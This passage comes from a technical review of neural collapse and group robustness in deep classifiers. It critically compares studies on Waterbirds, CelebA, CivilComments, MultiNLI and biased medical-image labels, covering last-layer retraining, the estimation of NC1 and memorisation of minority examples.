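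With biased labels, training NC1 was higher at first and fell more slowly. The gap was largest on CheXpert. Mouheb and colleagues infer that the mislabelled images initially stayed close to the other unhealthy images, which they resemble. By the end, training NC1 approached zero with either set of labels, so the networks had apparently memorised the wrong labels too. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) had found signs that memorising mislabelled examples makes collapse less complete. That fits the slower fall in NC1 but suggests that some extra spread might remain.

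### Can a classifier still read group membership from the features?

To test how much information the biased models' features contained about a patient's group, Mouheb and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict the group from those features. For comparison, they trained a separate model to predict it from the images. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

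Early in training, the features contained nearly as much information about group membership as the images did. After 200 epochs, how much remained depended on the dataset and the attribute. In the CheXpert features, race had become harder to infer, while sex was still easy to infer. Approaching collapse can therefore reduce subgroup information but does not necessarily remove it.

NC1 can be near zero while the features still carry information about sex, because with two labels it measures differences in only one direction, and a linear classifier can use differences in the others. The fall in information about race is harder to interpret because the test compared early and late models trained on biased labels, so it does not separate the effect of long training from that of memorising wrong labels.

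### What happened to test performance

The measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines the share of unhealthy images that the model detects with the share of its "unhealthy" predictions that are correct. Early in training, F1 was mostly about the same with biased labels as with correct ones. The exceptions were men in PAPILA, who had no wrong labels, and non-white patients in CheXpert. Both were the smaller group in their dataset.

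After 200 epochs a clear gap had opened. The group with wrong labels did worse in all six experiments, and the other group did worse in four. NC1 on test images was also higher for every group than after training on correct labels, especially in the smaller datasets. Mouheb and colleagues advise caution about statistical significance because each comparison uses ten runs.

The paper concludes that collapse can lower performance across subgroups in biased settings. But the models trained on correct labels also approached zero training NC1 and did better on the test set, so collapse alone cannot explain the gap. The harm came from fitting wrong labels, which forces the network to map similar images to opposite class means. Long training matters because the network needs it to memorise those labels.

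A mislabelled X-ray that reaches the mean of its labelled class is in the wrong class for the patient. In Waterbirds the labels are correct, so a waterbird on land belongs at the waterbird mean. The results of Mouheb and colleagues are therefore not evidence that merging correctly labelled groups does harm. Their relabelling did create a mild link between group and label, because it reduced the share of non-white CheXpert patients labelled unhealthy from 90.5% to about 68%, compared with 91.7% for white patients. This link is much weaker than that of an attribute that predicts the label in 95% of cases.

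### Why one study found a stall and the other near-collapse

The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Misleading image damage, correct labels | Wrong labels in one group |
| Number of labels | 10 | 2 |
| Images used for NC1 | Not stated, probably training | Training and test, separately |
| Length of training | 500 epochs | 200 epochs |
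| Late in training | Measures stop falling | Training NC1 near zero |

If Wang and colleagues measured collapse on test images, there is no conflict. Mouheb and colleagues also found that test features stayed spread out while training features came close to collapse.

If they used training images, the kind of bias does not obviously explain the difference. A damaged photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so it should be easier to merge with its class than a mislabelled X-ray, which shares its real features with the opposite class. The number of epochs cannot explain the difference either, because the longer run was the one that stalled. But epochs are a poor measure of progress towards collapse, because fitting the labels and merging the features can take very different amounts of time. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that,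 for networks trained by gradient descent with regularisation, the training loss and a measure of within-class spread converge on different time scales. The features may have merged at different speeds in the two studies.

The number of labels probably matters more. NC1 covers up to nine directions with ten labels but only one with two. With ten labels, a dog image with the damage typical of ship images is likely to be displaced along one of those nine directions. The number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found the same two stages on Dogs & Cats, which has only two labels.

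The most important difference may be in which values of NC1 count as near zero. In the HAM10000 experiment with women, less than 2% of the images labelled healthy are mislabelled. If all of these sat exactly on the decision boundary and every other image sat at +5 or −5, NC1 would be about 0.007, which looks like zero on a chart that starts at a much higher value. The formula in *Appendix for Fairness of Neural Collapse* also averages the within-class spread over all images rather than over classes, so the mislabelled images in CheXpert, which belong to the much smaller class, count for less than they would under the usual measure.

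The two results are therefore compatible. A network's overall NC1 can approach zero while its rare examples are still far from their class mean, and a measure computed on the rare examples alone would show that they haven't collapsed. In many networks used in practice, even the overall NC1 may not approach zero, since Hill and colleagues saw no strong evidence of collapse on Waterbirds or CelebA within the usual length of training. Testing whether minority groups resist merging would require measuring how far minority training images are from their own class mean, late in training and with correct labels.

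## Do models trained on the standard benchmarks collapse at all?

Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on datasets such as Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, rather than on Corrupted CIFAR-10 or the medical image datasets. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or neutral, and its spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a gender or a religion. Hill and colleagues estimated NC1 on all four standard datasets, and it did not approach zero on any of them. If models fail on minority groups without having collapsed, something other than collapse must explain the failure. However, Hill and colleagues probably measured different features from the ones the final classifier uses, which weakens the evidence.

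### A hypothesis about last-layer retraining

They were trying to explain a 2023 result on last-layer retraining. LaBonte and two co-authors had reported that fitting a new final classifier on held-out data raised worst-group accuracy even when that data had the same group imbalance as the training data. The reason was unclear, because the new classifier was not trained on a larger share of minority examples than the old one.

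Hill and colleagues first answered with the hypothesis that collapse to class means dominated by the majority biases the original classifier. A new classifier might do better if fitted to held-out features, which would not have collapsed. They also had reason to expect this second stage to produce a good classifier. On separable data, gradient descent with the logistic loss slowly turns a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Under certain conditions on the data, that solution also has the best worst-group accuracy.

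### NC1 barely falls after the first few epochs

For the image datasets, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For the text datasets, they used BERT-Base, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They tracked NC1 for more than three times the usual number of training steps, with three runs per dataset.

NC1 fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. At the end of training, its values on the training set and on held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. If the training features had collapsed while the held-out features stayed spread out, the gap should have been much larger. Swin-Tiny, an image transformer about the size of ResNet-50, gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

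The minority hardly affects NC1, so a high value must come mostly from spread among the majority images and is not evidence that the two groups stay apart.

### The measurements probably cover the whole feature map

In ResNet-50, the last convolutional block computes 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid over the image. A pooling step then averages each number over the 49 cells, and the final classifier receives only the 2,048 averages. But Hill and colleagues report a feature dimension of 100,352 for ResNet-50, which is 2,048 × 49. Their other figures fit the same pattern.

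| Network and dataset | Reported dimension | Factors | Usual input to the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds and CelebA | 100,352 | 2,048 numbers × 49 cells | 2,048 |
| Swin-Tiny, Waterbirds and CelebA | 37,632 | 768 numbers × 49 cells | 768 |
| BERT-Base, CivilComments | 168,960 | 768 numbers × 220 tokens | 768 |
| BERT-Base, MultiNLI | 98,304 | 768 numbers × 128 tokens | 768 |

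A token is a word or part of a word. BERT computes a vector for each one, and its classifier normally uses only the vector at the start of the text.

The paper calls these "vectorized" dimensions and does not discuss pooling, so the arithmetic is indirect evidence. The memory requirements support the same conclusion. An exact calculation of NC1 stores two square matrices, which take 150 GiB at 100,352 dimensions, and Hill and colleagues developed an approximation to avoid using that much memory. At 2,048 dimensions the two matrices would take only 64 MiB, so the approximation would be unnecessary.

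This matters because neural collapse concerns the vector the classifier receives. Suppose a feature map has two cells, and a waterbird produces a 1 in the cell where it appears and a 0 in the other, while a landbird produces −1 and 0. If 80% of birds of each kind appear in the first cell, the class means are (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.8, −0.2), and NC1 for the maps is 0.062. After average pooling, every waterbird has the value 0.5 and every landbird −0.5, so NC1 is exactly zero. Measuring NC1 only before pooling would therefore not show that the classes have collapsed completely.

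The error can also go the other way. Let the first cell be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let the second be 1 or −1 at random. The class means differ only in the first cell, which doesn't vary within either class, so NC1 is zero for the maps but 0.5 for the pooled values.

For photographs the first kind of error seems more likely, because birds appear in different places and the training loss never compares the maps cell by cell. The problem should be worse for text, where two comments with the same label can have entirely different words at the same position. This variation would appear in both training and held-out data, which could explain why the two values of NC1 were so close. The result is decent evidence that the full maps did not collapse, but it doesn't show whether the pooled vectors did.

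### How accurate is the estimate?

Hill and colleagues approximate the trace of M = Σ_W Σ_B†, which defines NC1, by using random vectors. They draw a few vectors z whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and average the values of zᵀMz. This works because the expected value of zᵀMz equals the trace of M. They compute each value with matrix-vector products, so they never have to store M. They use ten random vectors for the image datasets and three for the text datasets.

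They argue that the relative error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. This assumes that M has many eigenvalues of comparable size, but with two labels the class means differ in only one direction, so M has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Their variance formula then gives a relative variance of at least 2/r for r random vectors, so the standard error is at least 45% with ten vectors and 82% with three. For MultiNLI, which has three labels, it is at least 58% with three vectors. Averaging over three runs reduces the error, but the curves remain noisy.

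The method also uses a solver to find a vector x with Σ_B x = z. This equation almost never has an exact solution, because Σ_B has such low rank. A least-squares solver that starts from zero gives the same answer as the pseudo-inverse, but other solvers might not.

Noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a real collapse, which usually lowers NC1 by several orders of magnitude. There is also a simple way to avoid it. With two labels, let δ be half the difference between the class means. Then

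NC1 = δᵀΣ_W δ / (2‖δ‖⁴).

The numerator is the within-class variance of the products h·δ. One pass through the data gives the class means and a second gives this variance, so the calculation is exact and needs very little memory at any dimension. It would work as well on the pooled vectors, and on each group separately.

### Fine-tuning may stop well short of collapse

The pooled vectors may well not have collapsed either. A pretrained network starts with features that distinguish a thousand kinds of object, including many birds. It may be able to fit a few thousand new images without changing those features much.

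Hill and colleagues also used hardly any regularisation. Their highest learning rate is 10⁻⁵ and their weight decay is 10⁻⁴. In AdamW, their optimiser, weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by the product of the two, which is at most one part in a billion. A run of 100 epochs on Waterbirds takes about 15,000 steps, so weight decay shrinks the weights by at most about 0.0015% in total. The regularisation that slowly merges groups in the unconstrained feature model is therefore almost absent here. They also cropped and flipped the training images at random, which is another obstacle to collapse.

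Models trained on MultiNLI may never reach the terminal phase. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes on it, and none reached 100% training accuracy. Neural collapse theory describes training after the error reaches zero, so it makes no prediction for these models.

The measurements therefore describe ordinary training practice, in which the familiar worst-group failures occur. They don't show that models trained on Waterbirds or CelebA would avoid collapse if they were trained for longer, from random weights and with stronger weight decay.

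### What a new last layer can recover

Last-layer retraining gives evidence about the features that does not depend on NC1. If new waterbirds on land had exactly the same features as landbirds on land, no final classifier could tell them apart. So if a retrained classifier can, the features must contain the necessary information.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a method they call deep feature reweighting.

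1. They trained a network with ERM on the usual imbalanced training set.
2. They discarded its final classifier and kept the rest of the network fixed.
3. They drew a subset of the validation data in which every group had the same size. On Waterbirds this allows 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to the features of these images, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They repeated this for ten random subsets and averaged the weights.

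The table gives test accuracy before and after retraining. The last column, calculated from the worst-group figures, is the share of the worst-group error rate that it removed.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer | Worst-group error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 72% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 78% |
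| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 26% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 33% |

On the image datasets, most of the failure came from how the final classifier weighted the features. On the text datasets, most of the error remained. The features could still contain the missing information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. But group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels to reduce the worst group's loss, did only slightly better on MultiNLI (77.7%) and no better on CivilComments (69.9%).

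Kirichenko and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any minority images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds outweighed them in the ordinary images. For a given label, an image's score was approximately the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the simple picture that the features contain both a bird signal and a background signal.

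### How much of this comes from pretraining?

A network trained on Waterbirds without any images of waterbirds on land cannot have learned from that dataset how to classify them, so its ability to recognise the birds may have come largely from ImageNet. In that case, retraining shows that fine-tuning did not erase the pretrained information, but it is weaker evidence of what training on biased data alone would produce.

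The Dominoes experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues address this because they did not use pretraining. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious attribute. The bottom half defines the label and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. The researchers trained a ResNet-20 on each version, then fitted a new classifier on group-balanced data.

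When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, the new classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When they always agreed, the original network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but the new classifier still did well on the digits and the clothing. It failed on the cars and trucks, where the bottom half was much harder to learn than the top. So ordinary training usually preserves the useful information when there are some minority examples, but a shortcut that is easy and reliable enough can keep the network from learning it.

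Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same kind of retraining to compare networks trained in different ways. ERM features were highly competitive with those from methods designed to improve group robustness. Architecture and pretraining greatly affected feature quality, while strong regularisation was unnecessary. With well-chosen networks they reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds, 92% on CelebA and 50% on WILDS-FMOW, a benchmark of satellite images. If ERM did much damage of its own to the features on these benchmarks, methods that protect the minority during training should produce clearly better ones, so such damage is unlikely.

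### What retraining says about merged training features

These results are consistent with the claim that the training features of subgroups merge. The new classifier learns from held-out images and makes predictions on test images, and the network was trained on neither set. As in the model of Xue and colleagues, the features of subgroups can coincide on the training set and still differ on new data. Successful retraining also doesn't show how large that difference is, since larger weights can compensate for a small difference.

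On Waterbirds, the new classifier identifies more than nine in ten birds correctly in every group, so most waterbirds on land cannot have the same features as landbirds on land. This does rule out a strong version of the claim that minority test features fall near the wrong class mean. The features of waterbirds on land could still lie closer to the landbird mean than to the waterbird mean.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on held-out data worked significantly better than reusing training data. This fits the idea that the features of training images are unrepresentative of those of new images, which could be explained by either partial collapse or memorisation of the individual minority images. Once the network has fitted every training image, a new classifier trained on the same images can also fit them all by relying on what the network memorised, so it learns little about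 which features work on new images.

### Group balance explains the gain

With their first hypothesis in doubt, Hill and colleagues turned to the composition of the held-out data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. They kept the total amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equal in size.

Retraining improved worst-group accuracy significantly only when the held-out data had a better group balance than the training data, and reduced it when the held-out data was less balanced. Retraining with a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network with that balance. Across the range of balances, the correlation between the two accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, and 0.74 and 0.80 on the other two datasets.

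On the standard datasets, too, retraining without any balancing gave no clear improvement over ERM. The apparent gains from such retraining in 2023 had other causes. For Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and on water. For CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with a class-balancing method that lowers worst-group accuracy, so retraining had more room to improve it. A related method called automatic feature reweighting achieves better balance indirectly. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Examples with low p often belong to minority groups.

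This is evidence against the collapse hypothesis that does not depend on the unpooled measurements, because retraining uses the vectors that the classifier receives. If the original classifier failed because it was trained only on collapsed features, training a new one on uncollapsed features should have helped without a change in group balance, but it didn't. The test still cannot rule out collapse itself. When 95% of the held-out birds appear on their usual background, retraining still favors a classifier that uses the background, whether or not the training features collapsed.

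### Why a classifier underuses the information it has

Hill and colleagues also found little support for the maximum-margin part of the hypothesis. They compared each group's test accuracy with its smallest margin on the held-out data, which is the score of the correctly classified example closest to the decision boundary. The correlations were below 0.3 on Waterbirds, at most 0.53 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. The retrained classifiers were still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. In theory, the worst-case distance to that solution shrinks in proportion to log log t / log t, where t is the number of steps. Going from ten thousand steps to a million reduces this ratio only from 0.24 to 0.19.

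*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) describes the data for last-layer retraining as often not linearly separable, so there may be no separating solution to approach. One would expect this lack of separability if the features of new images stay spread out.

Reaching the maximum margin might not help anyway. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the maximum-margin classifier favours directions in which the features vary a lot. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Suppose the bird signal is +1 or −1 and the background signal is +5 or −5. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 1, which has a squared length of 1, while one that uses only the background needs a weight of 0.2, which has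 a squared length of 0.04. The background gives the wrong score for minority examples, but if there are enough noise coordinates, the classifier can fit those examples individually while adding little to its squared length.

In their simulations, the background agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the background, and its worst-group accuracy on new data fell as they added noise coordinates. Whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. In this explanation, a preference for small weights is enough to make the classifier use the background even though the features contain the bird signal, and collapse plays no part.

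### When long training does harm the minority

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CelebA and CivilComments using two common ways of balancing the classes, which were drawing examples of the smaller class more often and giving them more weight in the loss. With both methods, worst-group accuracy on the test set fell dramatically over long training. They call this drop in accuracy "catastrophic collapse", which is different from neural collapse.

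They attribute the decline to overfitting. CelebA has 5.71 times as many non-blond as blond training images, so balancing the classes makes each of the 1,387 blond men count 5.71 times as much as before. The network can then memorise those particular men instead of learning what blond men have in common. Balancing the classes by removing images from the larger one, which repeats no images, did not cause the decline.

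Late training harmed the model's predictions on the minority, but its features retained the information needed to correct them. Hill and colleagues took a CelebA network with very poor worst-group accuracy after weighted training and retrained its last layer on class-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy recovered to within one standard deviation of that of the best fully trained network.

### Minority features are more spread out

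LaBonte and colleagues also compared the spread of features within each group, using networks fine-tuned with balanced classes on all four benchmarks. They computed the covariance matrix of each group's features around the group's own mean and took its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction where the group varies most. They then divided the minority group's eigenvalue by the majority group's in each class.

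The ratio was at least 1 for every class, except in one run for the non-blond class in CelebA. In this sense the minority features are less collapsed than the majority features. The class with the highest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. But the ratio does not measure absolute size, and would be the same if both groups had shrunk by a factor of a million. Nor does it measure the distance between the groups, because each covariance is computed around the group's own mean. LaBonte and colleagues describe their features as the "vectorized" output of the penultimate layer, so these may also be unpooled maps.

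Small samples could produce some of the difference. The largest eigenvalue of a sample covariance matrix tends to be too high when examples are few and dimensions are many. For 1,000 dimensions of pure noise with variance 1, random matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about 27 for a sample of 56 and about 3.9 for a sample of 1,057. Two groups the size of the waterbird groups would then have a ratio of 7 even if their features followed the same distribution. Real features vary mainly in a few directions, which makes the bias smaller. The bias should also be small on CivilComments, whose smallest group has 12,731 training examples, so the result there is better evidence. The one exception, the non-blond class in CelebA, has almost as many men as women, so it is consistent with either explanation.

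### Blurring the training images

Perturbing the inputs can distinguish minority from majority examples even when a network classifies nearly all of them correctly. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred each training image and recorded whether the predicted label changed.

| Group | Training images | Share whose label changed |
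|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Blurring flagged 462 images. Only 169 of them belonged to minority groups, because even a small percentage of the majority is a large number of images. Kumar still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% by retraining the network so that flagged and unflagged images of each class appeared equally often. Using the true groups instead of the flags gave 85.8%. These figures come from a single run on one dataset.

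Kumar interprets this to mean that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule but memorises minority images one by one, which makes its predictions for them fragile. A simpler possible explanation is that blurring, which removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes, probably damages the bird more than the background. If the score is roughly the sum of a bird signal and a background signal, weakening the bird signal makes the label depend mostly on the background. The label then changes for minority images and stays the same for majority images, whether or not the network memorised anything. Blurring only the background, or only the bird, would help distinguish the two explanations.

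Either way, the test does not show that the groups' training features are separate. A network can compute identical features for two images from different evidence, and blurring the images would then move their features in different directions. The network can therefore treat the groups differently even if their training features have merged.

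## Where do minority test examples fall, and how confident are the errors?

Even if the network maps every training image of a waterbird on land exactly to the waterbird mean, it could map a new one somewhere else. Researchers have measured the spread of test features on ordinary image datasets, but the evidence for minority groups is mostly indirect.

### Two kinds of test collapse

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui et al.) defines two ways collapse could extend to new images. In weak test collapse, the features of every new image converge to one of K points, where K is the number of labels, but the point may belong to the wrong label. In strong test collapse, the features of each image converge to the point of its most likely label. Both definitions require this convergence as the number of training steps grows, for training sets of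 any size.

If the features of new images of waterbirds on land converged to the landbird mean, that would be weak collapse without strong collapse. The third claim, that minority test features fall near the wrong mean, is an approximate version of this for one group.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic because a network trained on ten images would have to send nearly every new image to the correct class's point, making it an almost perfect classifier. Weak test collapse is possible, because one could add layers that replace the features with a code for the predicted label. Every misclassified example would then sit exactly at the wrong class's point. Hui and colleagues think ordinary networks are unlikely to collapse this way, since they would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of points.

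### Does collapse carry over to new images?

To find out, they trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of objects). They used no data augmentation and trained until the loss was below 10⁻⁵. They measured collapse by dividing the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. On the training set, this ratio usually fell close to zero, with exceptions such as VGG on CIFAR-10. On the test set, it stayed well above the training value and never became negligible.

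This measure can't distinguish test examples that land on the wrong class mean from test examples that are spread out around the means. Suppose that a ten-class network with a 5% error rate puts every test image exactly on one of the class means, and that its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. The measure is then about 0.12, entirely because of the errors, while the distance to the nearest cluster centre, whatever its label, is zero. Hui and colleagues also measured this second distance for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It was lower than the first measure but did not approach zero either, so the test features were spread out around the cluster centres.

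Increasing the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, with training stopped at the same loss, made test features less spread out and training features more spread out. If the same holds for groups within a class, the features of new images from a rare group should be more spread out than those from a common group, but the experiment did not include groups.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, conclude that collapse does generalise to new images. For two classes with feature variances Var₁ and Var₂ and means μ₁ and μ₂, they use the measure

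V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

They prove that, with high probability,

V_new ≤ (V_train + B)(1 + A)²,

where A and B depend on how much the average features and their average squared lengths differ between the training images and the classes as a whole. These differences typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class. With enough images and well-separated class means, a small V in training therefore implies a small V on new images. In their experiments on four image datasets, V fell during training on both training and test images.

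The disagreement is largely about what counts as collapse. Galanti and colleagues show that test features become more concentrated and that more data helps. Hui and colleagues reply that this counts as collapse only if the spread tends to zero for a training set of fixed size. Both papers are consistent with test features that are fairly concentrated but still far from a single point.

V can be small even when the network misclassifies every minority image. Suppose that two classes have their majority images at +1 and −1 on a line, and that the 5% of each class in the minority group all lie at the wrong class's point. V is then only 0.059. The theorem also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, but in the Waterbirds test set, half of each class belongs to the minority group. With that split, the two class means in the example would coincide and V would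 be infinite.

### How memorisation can separate training from test features

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains how a network can fit minority training images without learning to recognise new ones. An overparameterised model has more capacity than it needs to fit its training set. In the paper's mathematical model, each example has a core feature that reflects the label, a spurious feature, and a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so the classifier can change one example's score by putting weight along its noise vector, with little effect on the other scores.

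A simplified version shows what this does to the position of an image. Let the bird signal be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background signal +1 for water and −1 for land. The network computes

z = c × bird + (1 − c) × background + memorised correction,

where c is the share of the bird signal. A waterbird on water has z = 1 without any correction. A waterbird on land has z = 2c − 1, so the network fits a training image of this kind by adding a correction of 2(1 − c), which brings it to +1. The training images of both groups now coincide at the waterbird mean. A new waterbird on land gets no correction and stays at 2c − 1.

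If c = 0, the new image lands on the landbird mean, at −1. If c = 0.4, it lands at −0.2, just past the midpoint. In both cases, the training features have merged completely at the correct mean. The position of a new minority image depends on how much the network relies on the bird.

A network may memorise minority images instead of relying on the bird because this requires less memorising overall. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a classifier that uses only the spurious feature needs to memorise only the minority, while one that uses only a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples. Memorising lengthens the weight vector, and the maximum-margin solution is the shortest vector that fits the data. For instance, if noise with variance 1 blurs the bird signal, the signal has the wrong sign in 16% of images. On a training set the size of Waterbirds, a classifier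 that uses only the bird would then have to memorise at least 760 images, compared with 240 for one that uses only a clean background signal.

Their theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a sufficiently overparameterised model, but it applies only when the minority makes up at most one in 2,001 training examples and the spurious feature has almost no noise. The minority share in Waterbirds is about 100 times that limit, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the benchmark result.

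The experiments show the same pattern under less extreme conditions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues gave minority groups more weight in the loss, so that every group counted equally, and varied model size.

| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest ResNet-10 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide ResNet-10 | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
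| Waterbirds, many random features | 0% | 42.4% or more |

The wide CelebA networks mislabeled more than half of the test images of blond men, even though they had fitted every training image. The Waterbirds result is more informative about neural collapse because only the final classifier was trained. The features came from a pretrained ResNet-18 followed by a random layer, both fixed, so they could not collapse during training. Collapse was therefore not necessary for the Waterbirds errors.

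Reducing the amount of data supports the memorisation explanation. If each of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 images, a background-only classifier must memorise 112 of the 224 images, while a bird-only classifier with the same noise as before must memorise about 36, so relying on the bird now requires less memorisation. On CelebA, an overparameterised network trained on equal groups had a worst-group error of 15.1%, despite using only 3.4% of the training data.

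This account does not fully explain the geometry of collapse, because in the mathematical model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues only the final classifier memorises training examples. It corrects their scores without moving their features. For minority training features to reach their class mean, the earlier layers must also respond to the peculiarities of individual images.

### Where networks memorise minority images

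*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorisation inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers switched off individual channels, the units of a convolutional layer, and recorded how each group's accuracy changed. They chose channels with large weights or with large gradients for the group in question.

Switching off up to three channels chosen by gradient changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 percentage points in a minority group, but by at most 2.15 in a majority group. In a layer-by-layer search, the influential channels were spread over several early layers rather than concentrated near the output. Memorisation in early layers could move an image's last-layer features to its class mean, as the geometric account requires.

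Comparing training images with test images is a better check for memorisation. Minority images may be close to the decision boundary, in which case almost any disturbance would change their predicted labels. But this should affect minority test images about as much as minority training images. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the channels with the largest weights.

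| Channels removed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

Training accuracy for waterbirds on land changed much more than test accuracy, which suggests that these channels helped the network recognise particular training images. But the evidence is thin. The group has only 56 training images, so a change of 10.72 points is six images, and for landbirds on water the difference disappeared when three channels were removed. The figures are also net changes, so some images that became correct may have cancelled out others that became wrong.

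A more serious limitation is that the network was not in the terminal phase of training. It correctly classified only 47.8% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land in the training set, compared with 35.7% and 57.0% in the test set. Most of the minority error was therefore already present on the training set, and memorisation can explain only the further drop of about 12 points. The experiment shows where a network may begin to store minority images, but not what happens once it has fitted all of them.

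You et al. also fine-tuned the network to produce similar features with and without its influential channels, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. They attribute the gain to less memorisation, but they had also changed the classification loss from cross-entropy to squared error. With cross-entropy, accuracy rose only to 71.3%.

### An accuracy gap requires different features

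*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) argues, without measuring distances, that if a classifier is less accurate on one subclass than on another, their test features must be distributed differently. The classifier's prediction depends only on the features, so it would be equally accurate on two subclasses with the same distribution of features.

The accuracy gap also sets a minimum for how well the features distinguish the groups. In the test results of You and colleagues, the network correctly classified 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 57.0% of waterbirds on land. In an equal mix of the two, guessing "on land" whenever the network predicts a landbird and "on water" otherwise would be right 69.6% of the time. A method that used the full feature vector could do at least as well.

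This rules out the version of the collapse hypothesis in which new waterbirds on land and on water merge completely, because the network would then have the same error rate on both, wherever they merged. The merging on new images that Chen and colleagues prove for supervised contrastive training could likewise make the groups impossible to tell apart, but it could not make the classifier worse on one than on the other.

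The argument doesn't rule out that new waterbirds on land merge with the landbirds, which would separate them from other waterbirds and produce the accuracy gap. It also doesn't rule out that training features merged, because a network that classifies every training image correctly has no accuracy gap on the training set.

In separate work, Sohoni and colleagues trained networks with ERM and clustered the training images of each class by their features. On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster that contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, although these make up only 5% of their class. At least 19% of the images in that cluster were waterbirds on land. The groups had therefore not merged completely, but the cluster was far from pure. The networks were chosen by validation accuracy, so they may not have been far into the terminal phase.

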